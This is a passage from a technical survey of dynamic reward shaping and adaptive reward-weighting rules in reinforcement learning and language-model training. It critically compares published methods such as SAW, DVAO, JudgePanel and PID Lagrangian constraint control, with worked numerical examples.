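In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions that when a changing potential depends on the learner's progress, the guarantee applies to an enlarged problem that includes that progress, and may not carry over to the original task. Bahrpeyma adds that keeping the weight constant within each episode avoids this difficulty, since the fixed-potential theorem then covers each episode separately.

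Changing the potential during training can also cause problems for learners that reuse stored experience. Updating only the next state's potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both terms with the current potential preserves the cancellation but still changes the critic's target. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) improves its potential throughout training and cites Devlin and Kudenko's result as a guarantee. Bahrpeyma argues that the paper's description does not establish that the result applies.

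### A controller for a nuclear plant's potential

Seoung and Lee (2026), in *Automated Reward Shaping via Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Pressurizer Level Control*, built a controller that adjusts a potential. Its learner controls the water level in a simulated nuclear plant's pressuriser, the vessel that regulates coolant pressure. The potential is a function of the water level, with a shape described by seven numbers. Every 10 episodes, a small neural network takes the recent tracking error and how far the level recently fell below its target, then outputs seven new numbers.

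Seoung and Lee ran eight experiments of about 10,000 episodes each. When the level had to fall to 50%, a controller scored only on tracking finished with a mean squared error of 303.5 and an undershoot measure of 1.414. Weighting undershoot ten times as heavily as error in the controller's score reduced the error to 266.8 and the undershoot to 0.011. When the level had to rise, weighting undershoot twenty times as heavily reduced it from 4.056 to 2.904 but raised the error from 50.7 to 88.4.

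These figures compare controllers with different scores. Seoung and Lee write that the shaping consistently speeds up convergence, but they report no run without shaping and no learning times, so their results don't establish a speed-up. They also rely on the invariance theorem without stating whether the potential is zero when an episode ends.

### Invariance does not guarantee faster learning

A potential has less influence on a policy-gradient learner than its formula suggests. It changes the return from step $t$ onwards by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting $\Phi(s_t)$ therefore leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, just as subtracting a critic's prediction does. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once the critic has fully adjusted to the potential, the advantages are the same as without shaping. The potential can therefore speed up learning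 only while the critic is still inaccurate.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, in Q-learning, a fixed potential produces the same updates as a different set of starting values. Learning can succeed or fail depending on those values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid an ideal potential, equal to the best achievable return from each state. It learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

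Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two valid potentials against no shaping on the lava task, with ten runs of 3 million steps each. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other used the shortest safe path.

| Shaping | Average success during training | Final success | Deaths in first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.76 | 22.5% of episodes |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 | 0.61 | 53.3% of episodes |
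| Shortest safe path | 0.84 | 0.93 | 28.9% of episodes |

The shortest-path potential helped because it leads through the gap. In most of its failures, the unshaped agent ran out of time before crossing the line of lava. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled early deaths. Its values rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but the zero rule also gave lava a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore earned a shaping reward of 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. This advantage cancels over a complete episode, but an untrained critic's value estimates don't yet reflect this.

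Even the better potential sometimes failed. With a wall instead of lava and a smaller field of view, three of the ten runs shaped with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all ten unshaped runs did. In *RECREG* (2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning, potential-based shaping destabilised one learner so badly that it settled on a policy that earned no reward. So even if a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, it may leave a learner that stops early with a worse one.

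### What happens when all the weights grow together

Most rewards are not potential-based, so a controller that adjusts their weights can change which policy is best. It can do so only by changing the ratios between the weights. Multiplying every weight by the same positive factor leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can still affect training.

In plain policy gradient, multiplying all the reward weights by the same factor acts like a change in the learning rate. The Adam optimiser largely cancels this change because it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, but the second average adjusts slowly. With Adam's usual settings and a steady gradient, doubling the weights makes the steps about 1.9 times as large after 35 updates and still about 1.2 times as large after 1,000. GRPO removes the factor immediately because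 it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The factor also matters if the training objective contains a term outside the weighted reward, such as an entropy bonus. Doubling the reward weights halves the bonus's relative influence, unless the code normalises the advantages. Some PPO code instead divides the total reward by a running estimate of its size. Raising a shaping weight can then shrink the task reward that the learner receives, so Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately.

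### Setting bounds on the weights

Requiring the weights to add up to one prevents the controller from accidentally changing the overall scale. The rewards need comparable units before applying this constraint. In the hopper's default settings, effort has only about 0.1% of the total weight, so a minimum share of 5% would multiply its influence by about 50. Dividing each reward by its typical size avoids this. That size should stay fixed because a running estimate would change the ratios during training.

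A *floor* keeps a weight from falling so low that it takes too long to recover. If a weight can rise by at most 10% per update, it needs 121 updates to grow from 0.000001 to 0.1, but only 25 from a floor of 0.01. The task reward needs a much higher floor, because a learner whose task weight is near zero is training almost entirely on guidance. If $\ell_i$ is the floor for reward $i$, the controller can choose non-negative shares $p_i$ that add up to one and set

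$$w_i = \ell_i + \Big(1-\sum_j \ell_j\Big)\,p_i$$

If the task reward has a floor of 0.5 and two shaping rewards each have a floor of 0.05, the controller distributes the remaining 0.4, so neither shaping weight can exceed 0.45 or be more than 0.9 times the task weight. This method also keeps every weight at or above its floor, whereas the common mistake of clipping the weights and then rescaling them to add up to one can push some back below.

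Whether 0.9 is low enough depends on the rewards. Suppose the task weight is 1, reaching the goal is worth $G$ after discounting, and a shaping reward pays between 0 and $B$ per step. A policy that never finishes earns at most $wB/(1-\gamma)$, so finishing is better if

$$w < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,G}{B}$$

For a goal that gives a reward of 1 after 20 steps, with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of up to 0.118 per step, keeping the weight on the bonus below about 0.07 rules out endless circling. The learner may still take detours on the way to the goal.

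Capping potentials helps for a different reason. The final state's potential is zero, so the reward for stepping into the goal is the goal reward minus the weighted potential of the previous state. If that weighted potential exceeds the goal reward, the learner's first success brings a negative reward and looks like a failure. Müller and Kudenko derive that the weighted potential should stay between 0 and 1 when the goal reward is 1, there are no other rewards and the learner's estimates start at zero.

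The controller should also keep weights non-negative wherever the designer knows that a reward measures something good. A negative weight on the hopper's effort reward would encourage the robot to waste energy. But when the designer doesn't know whether a weight should be positive or negative, this constraint can exclude the best solution. In Sorg, Singh and Lewis's foraging tasks, the best weights included one close to −1.

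A *maximum change per update* limits how much error each adjustment can add to the critic's predictions. If no weight changes by more than 10%, the return of any episode changes by at most 10% of the sum of the absolute values of its weighted parts. The controller can limit the change by moving the weights only a tenth of the way from their current values to the proposed ones. If both sets of weights satisfy the floors and caps and add up to one, the resulting weights do too. Caps are still necessary with a limit on each change, because ten increases of 10% multiply a weight by about 2.6.

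Robotics depends heavily on such bounds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successes in robot learning have used direct shaping rewards with no invariance guarantee. Fading these rewards out offers further protection. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a method that reduces an arbitrary shaping reward to zero by the end of training, so that the final objective is the original task. For this to work, the lower bound on the shaping weights must be zero late in the run, and the learner needs enough time left to unlearn habits that only the shaping reward made worthwhile.

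## Choosing the performance signal and computing weights from recent scores

A controller needs a performance signal and a rule for turning it into weights. The rules that researchers developed for language-model training in 2025 and 2026 mostly use the scores of the model's latest answers, which training already produces. Some rules raise the weight of a reward with a low average score, some check whether a reward has missed its target, and others check whether its scores still vary.

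### What the controller can read

Success on held-out tasks, which the learner never trains on, is closest to what the designer wants, but measuring it requires extra evaluation. Reducing the standard error of Hopper's 50-episode test from 7 points to 1 would take 2,500 episodes. Training scores are available without extra evaluation. If half of 512 independent training answers pass a check, the pass rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. Answers to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, so the actual standard error is somewhat larger.

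| Signal | Noise | Delay | Extra cost | Closeness to the task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on held-out tasks | High unless the test set is large | Until the next evaluation | Extra episodes or answers | Usually the task metric itself |
| Distance of a reward's average from a target | Low in large batches | None before smoothing | None | Only as close as the reward |
| Rate of improvement | Very high | At least two measurements | None | Shows change but not level |
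| Spread of scores within a batch | Low in large batches | None before smoothing | None | Weak |

The rate of improvement is noisy because it is the difference between two noisy measurements. With 512 answers per batch, the difference between consecutive pass rates has a standard error of 3.1 points. A learner that gains 10 points over 100 steps gains 0.1 points per step, about a thirtieth of that error. Comparing batches that are further apart makes the trend visible, but the learner has changed by then.

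The spread of scores is only weakly related to success. It is zero when every answer passes, and also when every answer fails.

Another weakness of all three training signals is that they come from the rewards the learner is trying to raise, so they can improve while the task metric does not. A designer can still update the weights from training scores and occasionally measure held-out success to check that the updates are helping with the task.

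### A moving average trades noise for delay

Controllers often smooth a noisy signal with an exponential moving average. After each batch, the controller moves its running average $\mu$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new score $\bar r$:

$$\mu_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{t-1} + \alpha\,\bar r_t$$

If the noise in different batches is independent, smoothing multiplies its standard deviation by $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. If the score is rising steadily, the average lags $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps behind it.

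| α | Noise that remains | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 1 step |
| 0.128 | 26% | 7 steps |
| 0.01 | 7% | 99 steps |

Suppose each batch has 2.2 points of noise and the learner gains 0.1 points per step. With α = 0.128, the average has 0.6 points of noise and is 0.7 points too low. With α = 0.01, the noise falls to 0.16 points, but the average lags by 99 steps and is about 10 points too low. The lag matters most for skills that the learner picks up quickly. In *JudgePanel*, for example, the reward for correct formatting levels off after about 50 steps, and a controller with a 99-step lag would still treat formatting as a weakness long after that.

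### More weight where there is more room to improve

The value 0.128 comes from *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, in which Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) train language models to choose chess moves and explain them. They call their method verifiable process supervision because a program checks individual claims in the explanation. The seven checks include whether a move gives check, how likely it is to win, and how a strong chess engine would continue the game. Each check $k$ gives a reward between 0 and 1.

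The controller keeps a moving average $\mu_k$ of each reward and treats $1-\mu_k$ as its room for improvement. A *softmax*, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, converts this into weights:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((1-\mu_k)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((1-\mu_j)/T\big)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose three rewards average 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, leaving 0.05, 0.40 and 0.70 of room for improvement. At $T = 0.5$, the exponentials are 1.11, 2.23 and 4.06, and dividing each by their sum of 7.39 gives weights of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55. At $T = 1$ the weights are more even, at 0.23, 0.33 and 0.44, while at $T = 0.1$ the lowest-scoring reward gets 95% of the total weight.

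If the third reward then averages 0.40 in the next batch, its moving average rises only from 0.30 to 0.313. At a temperature of 0.5, its weight falls from 0.549 to 0.543, so one unusually good batch has little effect.

The temperature also limits the ratio between any two weights. Because room for improvement lies between 0 and 1, this ratio cannot exceed $e^{1/T}$, which is 2.7 at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 at 0.5. Kim and colleagues list a temperature of 1 and a floor of 0.05. With seven rewards, no weight can fall below 0.058 at that temperature, yet they report that the weight for spotting checks fell from 0.143 to the floor within 20 steps. That would require a lower temperature, as in the variant they describe in which the temperature falls as the rewards move apart.

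The adaptive weights apply only to the seven claims. The reward for choosing a good move has a fixed weight outside the softmax, so the controller can't shift weight from that reward to the claims.

Kim and colleagues compared adaptive with fixed weights on models first trained on either 10,000 or 1 million analysed positions. Adaptive weights brought modest gains with 10,000 positions. With 1 million, they reduced the average error in the claimed chance of winning from 21.97 to 18.66 percentage points and raised the overlap with the engine's continuation from 0.38 to 0.40. Kim and colleagues suggest that reweighting helps little when the model has learned too little about the subject to benefit from the harder rewards. The weights fit this explanation, since predicting the continuation received the largest weight, reaching 0.24 by step 300, although its average training reward stayed below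 0.05. A rule based on room for improvement can waste weight on a reward that the learner can't yet raise.

### More weight to rewards below their targets

Subtracting the average from 1 assumes that every reward can reach 1. If a noisy judge never awards more than 0.7, a learner that has reached that ceiling still appears to have 0.3 left to gain. The targets in *JudgePanel* avoid this problem. From a target $\rho_k$ and the gap $\delta_k = \rho_k - \bar r_k$, the controller computes a proposed weight:

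$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 + \alpha^{\pm}\delta_k)$$

It uses a larger rate, $\alpha^+$, when the reward is below its target and a smaller one, $\alpha^-$, when it is above. Weights therefore rise faster than they fall. The controller clips the proposal to a permitted range and moves part of the way towards it:

$$w_k \leftarrow \beta w_k + (1-\beta)\,\tilde w_k$$

If a reward has a weight of 0.25, a target of 0.9 and an average of 0.6, illustrative settings of $\alpha^+ = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$ give a proposed weight of 0.325 and a new weight of 0.2575. If the average stays at 0.6, the weight grows by 3% at every update and doubles after 24, unless it reaches its limit first. The softmax rule would leave the weights unchanged here because they depend only on the current averages, whereas *JudgePanel*'s weights also depend on how long the gap has lasted.

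The 14-billion-parameter judge was more accurate with adaptive weights under both GRPO and GDPO, the variant that normalises each reward separately. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 87.45% to 89.98% on RewardBench and from 83.98% to 85.64% on RM-Bench, two tests of how well a model picks the better of two answers. Under GDPO, it rose from 89.74% to 91.33% on RewardBench and from 84.98% to 87.54% on RM-Bench. Gains in all four comparisons are encouraging, but a separate ablation of the same component puts the GDPO gains at 1.73 and 2.30 points instead of 1.59 and 2.56, so the second decimal place means little.

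With four rewards, a designer who uses fixed weights must choose three ratios. *JudgePanel*'s controller needs four targets, upper and lower limits for each weight, two rates, a smoothing factor and an update interval. The extra tuning is worthwhile if targets are easier to guess than weights, as they may be for a format check that should almost always pass.

### More weight to rewards that have stopped rising

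A rule that reads the rate of improvement needs neither a ceiling nor a target. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, adapted an older rule for balancing training losses. They trained small models to write explanations of restaurant, hotel and film recommendations. With $K$ rewards, the weight on reward $k$ is

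$$w_k(t) = \frac{K\exp\big(h_k/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(h_j/\tau\big)}, \qquad h_k = \frac{r_k(t-2)}{r_k(t-1)}$$

where τ acts as the temperature. A reward that rose from 0.5 to 0.6 has $h = 0.83$ and one that stayed level has $h = 1$, so the level one gets more weight.

The ratio works only for positive rewards. One of the three rewards here is a penalty for drifting from the original model, and it is never above zero. Its weight goes up when it improves from −2 to −1 (a ratio of 2) and down when it worsens from −1 to −2 (a ratio of 0.5), the reverse of what the rule is meant to do. The ratio also jumps wildly when rewards are near zero.

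In an ablation on restaurant reviews, adding the rule raised the share of explanations that mentioned the assigned feature from 80.32% to 85.12%, and training fluctuated less. Zhao and colleagues used the rule for only one of their two tasks, because fixed weights easily balanced the other task's rewards.

### More weight to rewards whose scores still vary

Policy-gradient methods learn by comparing answers. If all the answers score the same on some reward, that reward gives the learner nothing to compare. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, therefore give more weight to rewards whose scores differ widely relative to their average. For each reward, their controller divides the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ across the batch by the mean $\mu_k$. This ratio is the *coefficient of variation*:

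$$c_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{c_k}{\sum_j c_j}$$

He and colleagues argue that a mastered reward is harmful as well as uninformative, because its leftover noise can cancel the signal from a reward the learner has only begun to earn. The scores below reproduce their example of four answers to one prompt. The mastered reward varies by 0.03 around its average, and only answer 1 has earned anything on the new reward.

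| Answer | Mastered reward | New reward | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO | Advantage with GRPO and SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.63 | 0.84 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, answer 1 is 0.03 above average on the new reward and 0.03 below average on the mastered one. These differences cancel, so GRPO gives it an advantage of 0. Answer 2 gets the largest advantage only because of noise.

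If the whole batch looked like this group, the coefficients of variation would be 0.022 for the mastered reward and 1.73 for the new one. SAW would give the new reward about 99% of the weight, and answer 1 would clearly score highest.

GDPO's separate normalisation still ranks answer 2 first, because it inflates the mastered reward's noise to ±1.41, almost as large as answer 1's 1.73 on the new reward. GDPO can also do worse than GRPO. If answer 1 had scored 0.40 on the new reward, GRPO would have ranked it first, but GDPO's advantages would not have changed, because normalisation discards the size of the difference. When He and colleagues combine SAW with GDPO, they therefore apply the weights after normalising and multiply them by the number of rewards to keep the overall scale.

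*JudgePanel*, by contrast, describes saturated rewards as contributing almost nothing under GDPO. Both descriptions can be right. Suppose 99% of answers pass a format check and each group has four answers. In 96% of groups, all four pass, so the format advantages are zero. In almost all the other groups, one answer fails, and GDPO gives it a format advantage of −1.73, no matter how rare such failures have become.

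But that failure is a real error that the learner should correct. The argument by He and colleagues applies best to rewards whose leftover variation is meaningless, such as small differences in a judge model's scores. Even then, noise unrelated to the answers tends to average out over many prompts, so it mainly slows learning.

For rewards that are either 0 or 1, SAW closely resembles a rule based on room for improvement. If a share $p$ of answers pass, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Pass rates of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30 give SAW weights of 0.09, 0.32 and 0.59, compared with 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55 from the softmax. The two rules differ when successes are very rare. SAW's weight on a reward climbs towards 1 as successes become rarer, but drops to zero if a batch contains none.

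The coefficient of variation also depends on where a reward's scale starts. SAW subtracts the lowest possible score from rewards that can be zero or negative. A reward with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a coefficient of 0.4. If the designer adds a penalty of −10 for a failure that never happens, the shifted mean becomes 10.5 and the coefficient falls to 0.019, even though the original scores are the same. He and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and note that they tested only two rewards at a time.

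In their main experiment, they trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. They tested the models on 3,331 cases from the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.25% | 34.57% |
| GRPO, equal weights | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
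| GDPO, equal weights | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

SAW's gain under GRPO corresponds to roughly 33 more correct cases on the smaller model and 3 more on the larger one. Each figure is an average over four evaluation runs, which reduces randomness from testing but not from training, and He et al. report no repeated training runs. GDPO beat GRPO by 1.27 points on one model and lost by 0.69 on the other, so differences of about a point may not be due to the methods.

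On a summarisation task, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 under GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 under GDPO. The same judge model scored the summaries in training and in testing, so some of the gain may come from fitting how that model scores. SAW's clearest advantage is its low overhead, as it made each training step less than 3% longer.

### When a variable weight cancels out

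Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, also weight rewards by their spread, but within each group of answers to a prompt. They start from GDPO's separately normalised advantages $A_k$ and multiply each by

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

where $w_k$ is a fixed weight and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group. But each $A_k$ is the reward minus its group mean, divided by that same $\sigma_k$. Substituting this in gives

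$$\sum_k \tilde w_k A_k = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k - \bar r_k)}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

DVAO's numerator is the weighted sum of the rewards, using the original fixed weights, minus the group mean. DVAO differs from GRPO only in the denominator, which is the weighted sum of the rewards' individual standard deviations instead of the standard deviation of the total. This makes advantages smaller when the rewards rank the answers differently, but it doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group. In SAW's four-answer example, DVAO gives advantages of 0, 0.52, −0.26 and −0.26, so answer 1 still gets no credit.

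DVAO nevertheless did well in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which gave all the methods equal weights. The maths models had to answer correctly within a length limit, and the tool-use models had to make correct calls in the right format.

| Method | Maths accuracy, 4B | Within length limit | Tool accuracy, 3B | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.78% | 90.41% | 36.10% | 5.66% |
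| GRPO on the summed rewards | 38.99% | 96.39% | 51.02% | 60.48% |
| Separate normalisation | 38.75% | 96.23% | 53.47% | 64.69% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% | 52.73% | 65.88% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% | 56.66% | 76.65% |

Results were similar with larger models. DVAO reached 47.49% on maths with an 8B model and 63.00% on tool use with a 7B model, against 46.26% and 58.38% for GRPO on the summed rewards. Because the weights cancel, these gains are evidence that DVAO scales advantages better, but they don't show whether adapting the balance between rewards helps.

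On maths, training with GDPO cut the 4B model's accuracy to about half its untrained level and the 8B model's from 33.31% to 14.69%, while nearly all answers met the length limit. GDPO did not have this problem on tool use. Separate normalisation can't be the whole explanation, since the version without GDPO's additional batch-wide normalisation reached 38.75%. An engineer who adds a controller should therefore use the same normalisation in the fixed-weight run, because otherwise a change in scaling can look like a benefit of adaptive weights.

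### Rewarding new Pareto points

Lu and colleagues propose two other methods for language models. One is for designers who can state the weights they prefer. After every training step, it tests the model on held-out problems and checks whether the result extends the Pareto front of the checkpoints so far. It measures the extension by *hypervolume*, the volume of outcomes that at least one checkpoint matches or beats. If the new checkpoint adds a volume $\Delta H$, the controller multiplies the next step's weighted rewards by

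$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta H)$$

The factor is 0.5 when the front doesn't move, and can approach 2. Suppose two checkpoints score (0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7) on two objectives. A new checkpoint at (0.7, 0.65) adds a rectangle of 0.1 by 0.15, an area of 0.015, which raises the factor only from 0.5 to 0.52.

The factor multiplies every reward equally, so it acts only as a learning rate that rises after a discovery. GRPO cancels any common factor, so it should train the same way with or without this method, apart from the effect of any penalty included in the reward itself. However, Lu and colleagues' GRPO results for an 8B model on maths problems do differ with and without the method.

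| Preferred weights | Fixed weights: accuracy, tokens, clarity | With the hypervolume factor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 0.832, 701, 0.962 | 0.850, 619, 0.970 |
| Balanced | 0.832, 687, 0.935 | 0.825, 683, 0.955 |
| Efficiency first | 0.837, 650, 0.970 | 0.840, 731, 0.967 |

All three measures improved in the first setting, accuracy fell in the balanced one, and answers became longer in the third. If the factor has no effect under GRPO, these differences of up to 0.018 in accuracy and about 80 tokens in length show how much results vary between runs. Lu and colleagues also tested REINFORCE and RLOO, a variant that compares each answer with the average of the others, and the factor does affect both algorithms. The method improved all three measures in four of the nine combinations of algorithm and weights.

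### Following helpful gradients

Lu and colleagues' other method does change the ratios. It is for designers who have no preferred weights, and it raises the weight of a reward whose gradient points in a direction that helps the rewards as a whole. For each reward, the controller computes

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\exp(\eta I_i/\mu)}{\sum_k w_k\exp(\eta I_k/\mu)}$$

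where the angle brackets are a dot product, η is a learning rate and μ here limits how fast the weights change. $I_i$ estimates how much a small step along reward $i$'s gradient would raise the sum of all the rewards. (A later section derives meta-gradients, which extend this idea over several updates.)

In the earlier two-parameter hopper example, the gradients were (−1, 2) for survival and (3, 1) for speed. They add up to (2, 3), so $I$ is 4 for survival and 9 for speed. If both weights start at 0.5 and $\eta/\mu$ is 0.1, one update changes them to 0.38 and 0.62. Speed gains mostly because its gradient is larger. Measuring speed in smaller units would make its gradient larger and raise its weight further.

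Lu and colleagues' rule can move weights in the opposite direction from a rule based on room for improvement. A reward that the learner never earns has no gradient, so this rule shrinks its weight, while the softmax rule would give it the most weight. Shrinking the weight avoids wasting effort on an impossible reward, but it can also lead the learner to neglect a reward it could earn with more exploration.

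The rule also assumes that the designer wants to maximise the unweighted sum of the rewards. Equal fixed weights already move the learner in the steepest direction for that sum. In the hopper example, the new weights increase the sum by more per update, but only because they make the step longer. For a step of the same length, equal weights increase the sum by about 3% more. Any advantage over equal weights must come from longer steps or from effects that build up over many updates.

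Early in training, the weight on short answers fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. Under GRPO, the adaptive run reached an accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.980. In the same set-up, the best fixed weighting for accuracy also reached 0.836, but used 831 tokens and had a clarity of 0.948. However, the efficiency-first weighting in the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping, reached 0.837 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. Changing those training settings helped fixed weights about as much as the controller did.

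With REINFORCE, adaptive weights reached an accuracy of 0.802, compared with 0.764 for the best fixed weights. Lu and colleagues found that identical REINFORCE runs with a constant learning rate converged at very different speeds, so they trained each method three times and reported only the fastest run. With RLOO, adaptive weights produced shorter and clearer answers, but accuracy was 0.820, below the 0.830 of the efficiency-first weights. On Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers reduced accuracy, and neither of their methods gained much.

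### Fewer steps but longer ones

Lu and colleagues base their claim of faster learning on the average training step at which each method produced the checkpoints on its Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Fixed weights | Hypervolume factor | Fixed weights, second set-up | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.5 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| REINFORCE | 63.8 | 65.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| RLOO | 61.1 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 60.5 |

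Gradient-based weights saved an average of 6.1 steps, or about 9%, while the hypervolume factor saved none. But each method has its own front, so the step counts don't show how quickly the methods reach the same performance. A run that stops improving early would also have a low average step count.

The gradient-based method also needs a separate gradient for every reward at each step. Lu and colleagues reduce the computation by using only the network's middle layers, but their gradient-based runs still averaged 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume runs on the same hardware. In He and colleagues' tests with two rewards, the method lengthened each GRPO step from 119 to 344 seconds on the 3B model, while SAW took 122. When each step takes nearly three times as long, training takes much longer even with 9% fewer steps. The gradient-based method raised accuracy by 0.86 points on the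 1.5B model but lowered it by 0.67 on the 3B model.

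## Holding a measure at a target with feedback control

Designers often know how much of something they will tolerate but not how heavily to weight it in the reward. For example, a designer may decide that a robot can touch hazards for at most 25 steps per episode, without knowing how many metres of progress would justify one more step of contact. A controller can measure these steps and adjust their weight in the reward until the average stays within the limit.

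### Adding up the violations

Let $J$ be the policy's expected return and $J_C$ its expected *cost*, the amount of something unwanted per episode. With a limit $d$ on the cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The standard method trains the learner on $J - \lambda J_C$, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes, the controller compares the cost with the limit:

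$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

With a limit of 25 and $K_I = 0.01$, an average cost of 35 raises λ by 0.1 per update and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when λ is zero and the cost is below the limit.

The multiplier is an ordinary reward weight, so the usual precautions apply. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, divide both weights by $1+\lambda$ so that they add up to one and a large $\lambda$ doesn't cause oversized policy updates. They also train separate critics for reward and cost because $\lambda$ may change quickly.

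Their main contribution was to treat the update as a problem in control engineering. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus $K_I$ times the sum of all violations so far. This is *integral control*, and it tends to oscillate. λ keeps growing while the cost is above its limit, so the penalty is heaviest just as the cost returns to the limit, and the cost overshoots below it. The cost has to stay below the limit for some time before λ falls far enough, and by then the cost is rising again.

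In a steady oscillation, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern while training Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, to press buttons without touching hazards.

### A worked example

The smallest example has a policy with one parameter, $x$, which is also its cost. The learner would choose $x = 3$ if it were free to, but the limit is 1. Let $m$ be the multiplier, and let a prime mark the rate of change over training time. The learner follows the gradient of $-\tfrac12(x-3)^2 - mx$, and the controller adds up violations at rate $a$:

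$$x' = -(x-3) - m, \qquad m' = a\,(x-1)$$

Differentiating the first equation gives $x'' = -x' - m'$. Substituting the second then gives

$$x'' + x' + a\,(x-1) = 0$$

This is the equation of a damped spring. The spring comes to rest at $x = 1$, where $m = 2$ by the first equation. Solutions have the form $e^{st}$ with $s^2 + s + a = 0$, so $s = \tfrac12(-1 \pm \sqrt{1-4a})$. When $a$ exceeds 1/4, the square root is imaginary and $x$ oscillates around the limit.

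The threshold means that the system doesn't oscillate when the controller is at least four times slower than the learner. With $m$ fixed, $x$ covers about 63% of the distance to its best response, $3 - m$, in one unit of time. If the learner were always at its best response, the controller would need $1/a$ units to remove 63% of a violation. Convergence proofs usually require a slow multiplier too, as a later section explains, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may violate the limit before a slow penalty takes full effect.

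### Adding a proportional term

Stooke and colleagues reduce the oscillation by making the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one. In the example, a proportional term of strength $b$ adds $b(x-1)$ to $m$, which adds $bx'$ to its rate of change:

$$x'' + (1+b)\,x' + a\,(x-1) = 0$$

Adding a proportional term of strength $b$ raises the damping from 1 to $1+b$, so the system oscillates only if $4a > (1+b)^2$. When $a = 4$, setting $b = 3$ is just enough to remove the oscillation. The resting point stays the same, because the proportional term is zero there.

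The table compares three controllers when the learner starts at $x = 3$ with no accumulated violations. The last column shows the amount by which $x$ exceeds the limit, summed over time.

| $a$ | $b$ | Lowest $x$ | Time until $x$ stays within 0.1 of the limit | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.11 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The slow controller never overshoots, but it has by far the largest total violation. The fast controller without a proportional term raises $m$ to 4.5, more than twice the required value, and drives $x$ almost to zero. With the proportional term, $m$ starts at 6 and falls as the violation shrinks, so $x$ dips only slightly below the limit.

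The same analysis works for a policy with many parameters. The damping then comes from the curvature of the weighted objective, and the proportional term adds damping in the direction that changes the cost. In the three-action problem discussed earlier, small updates made the weights and the policy circle the balanced point. This happened because the objectives are linear in the action probabilities, so they have no curvature to provide damping, but a proportional term would add some.

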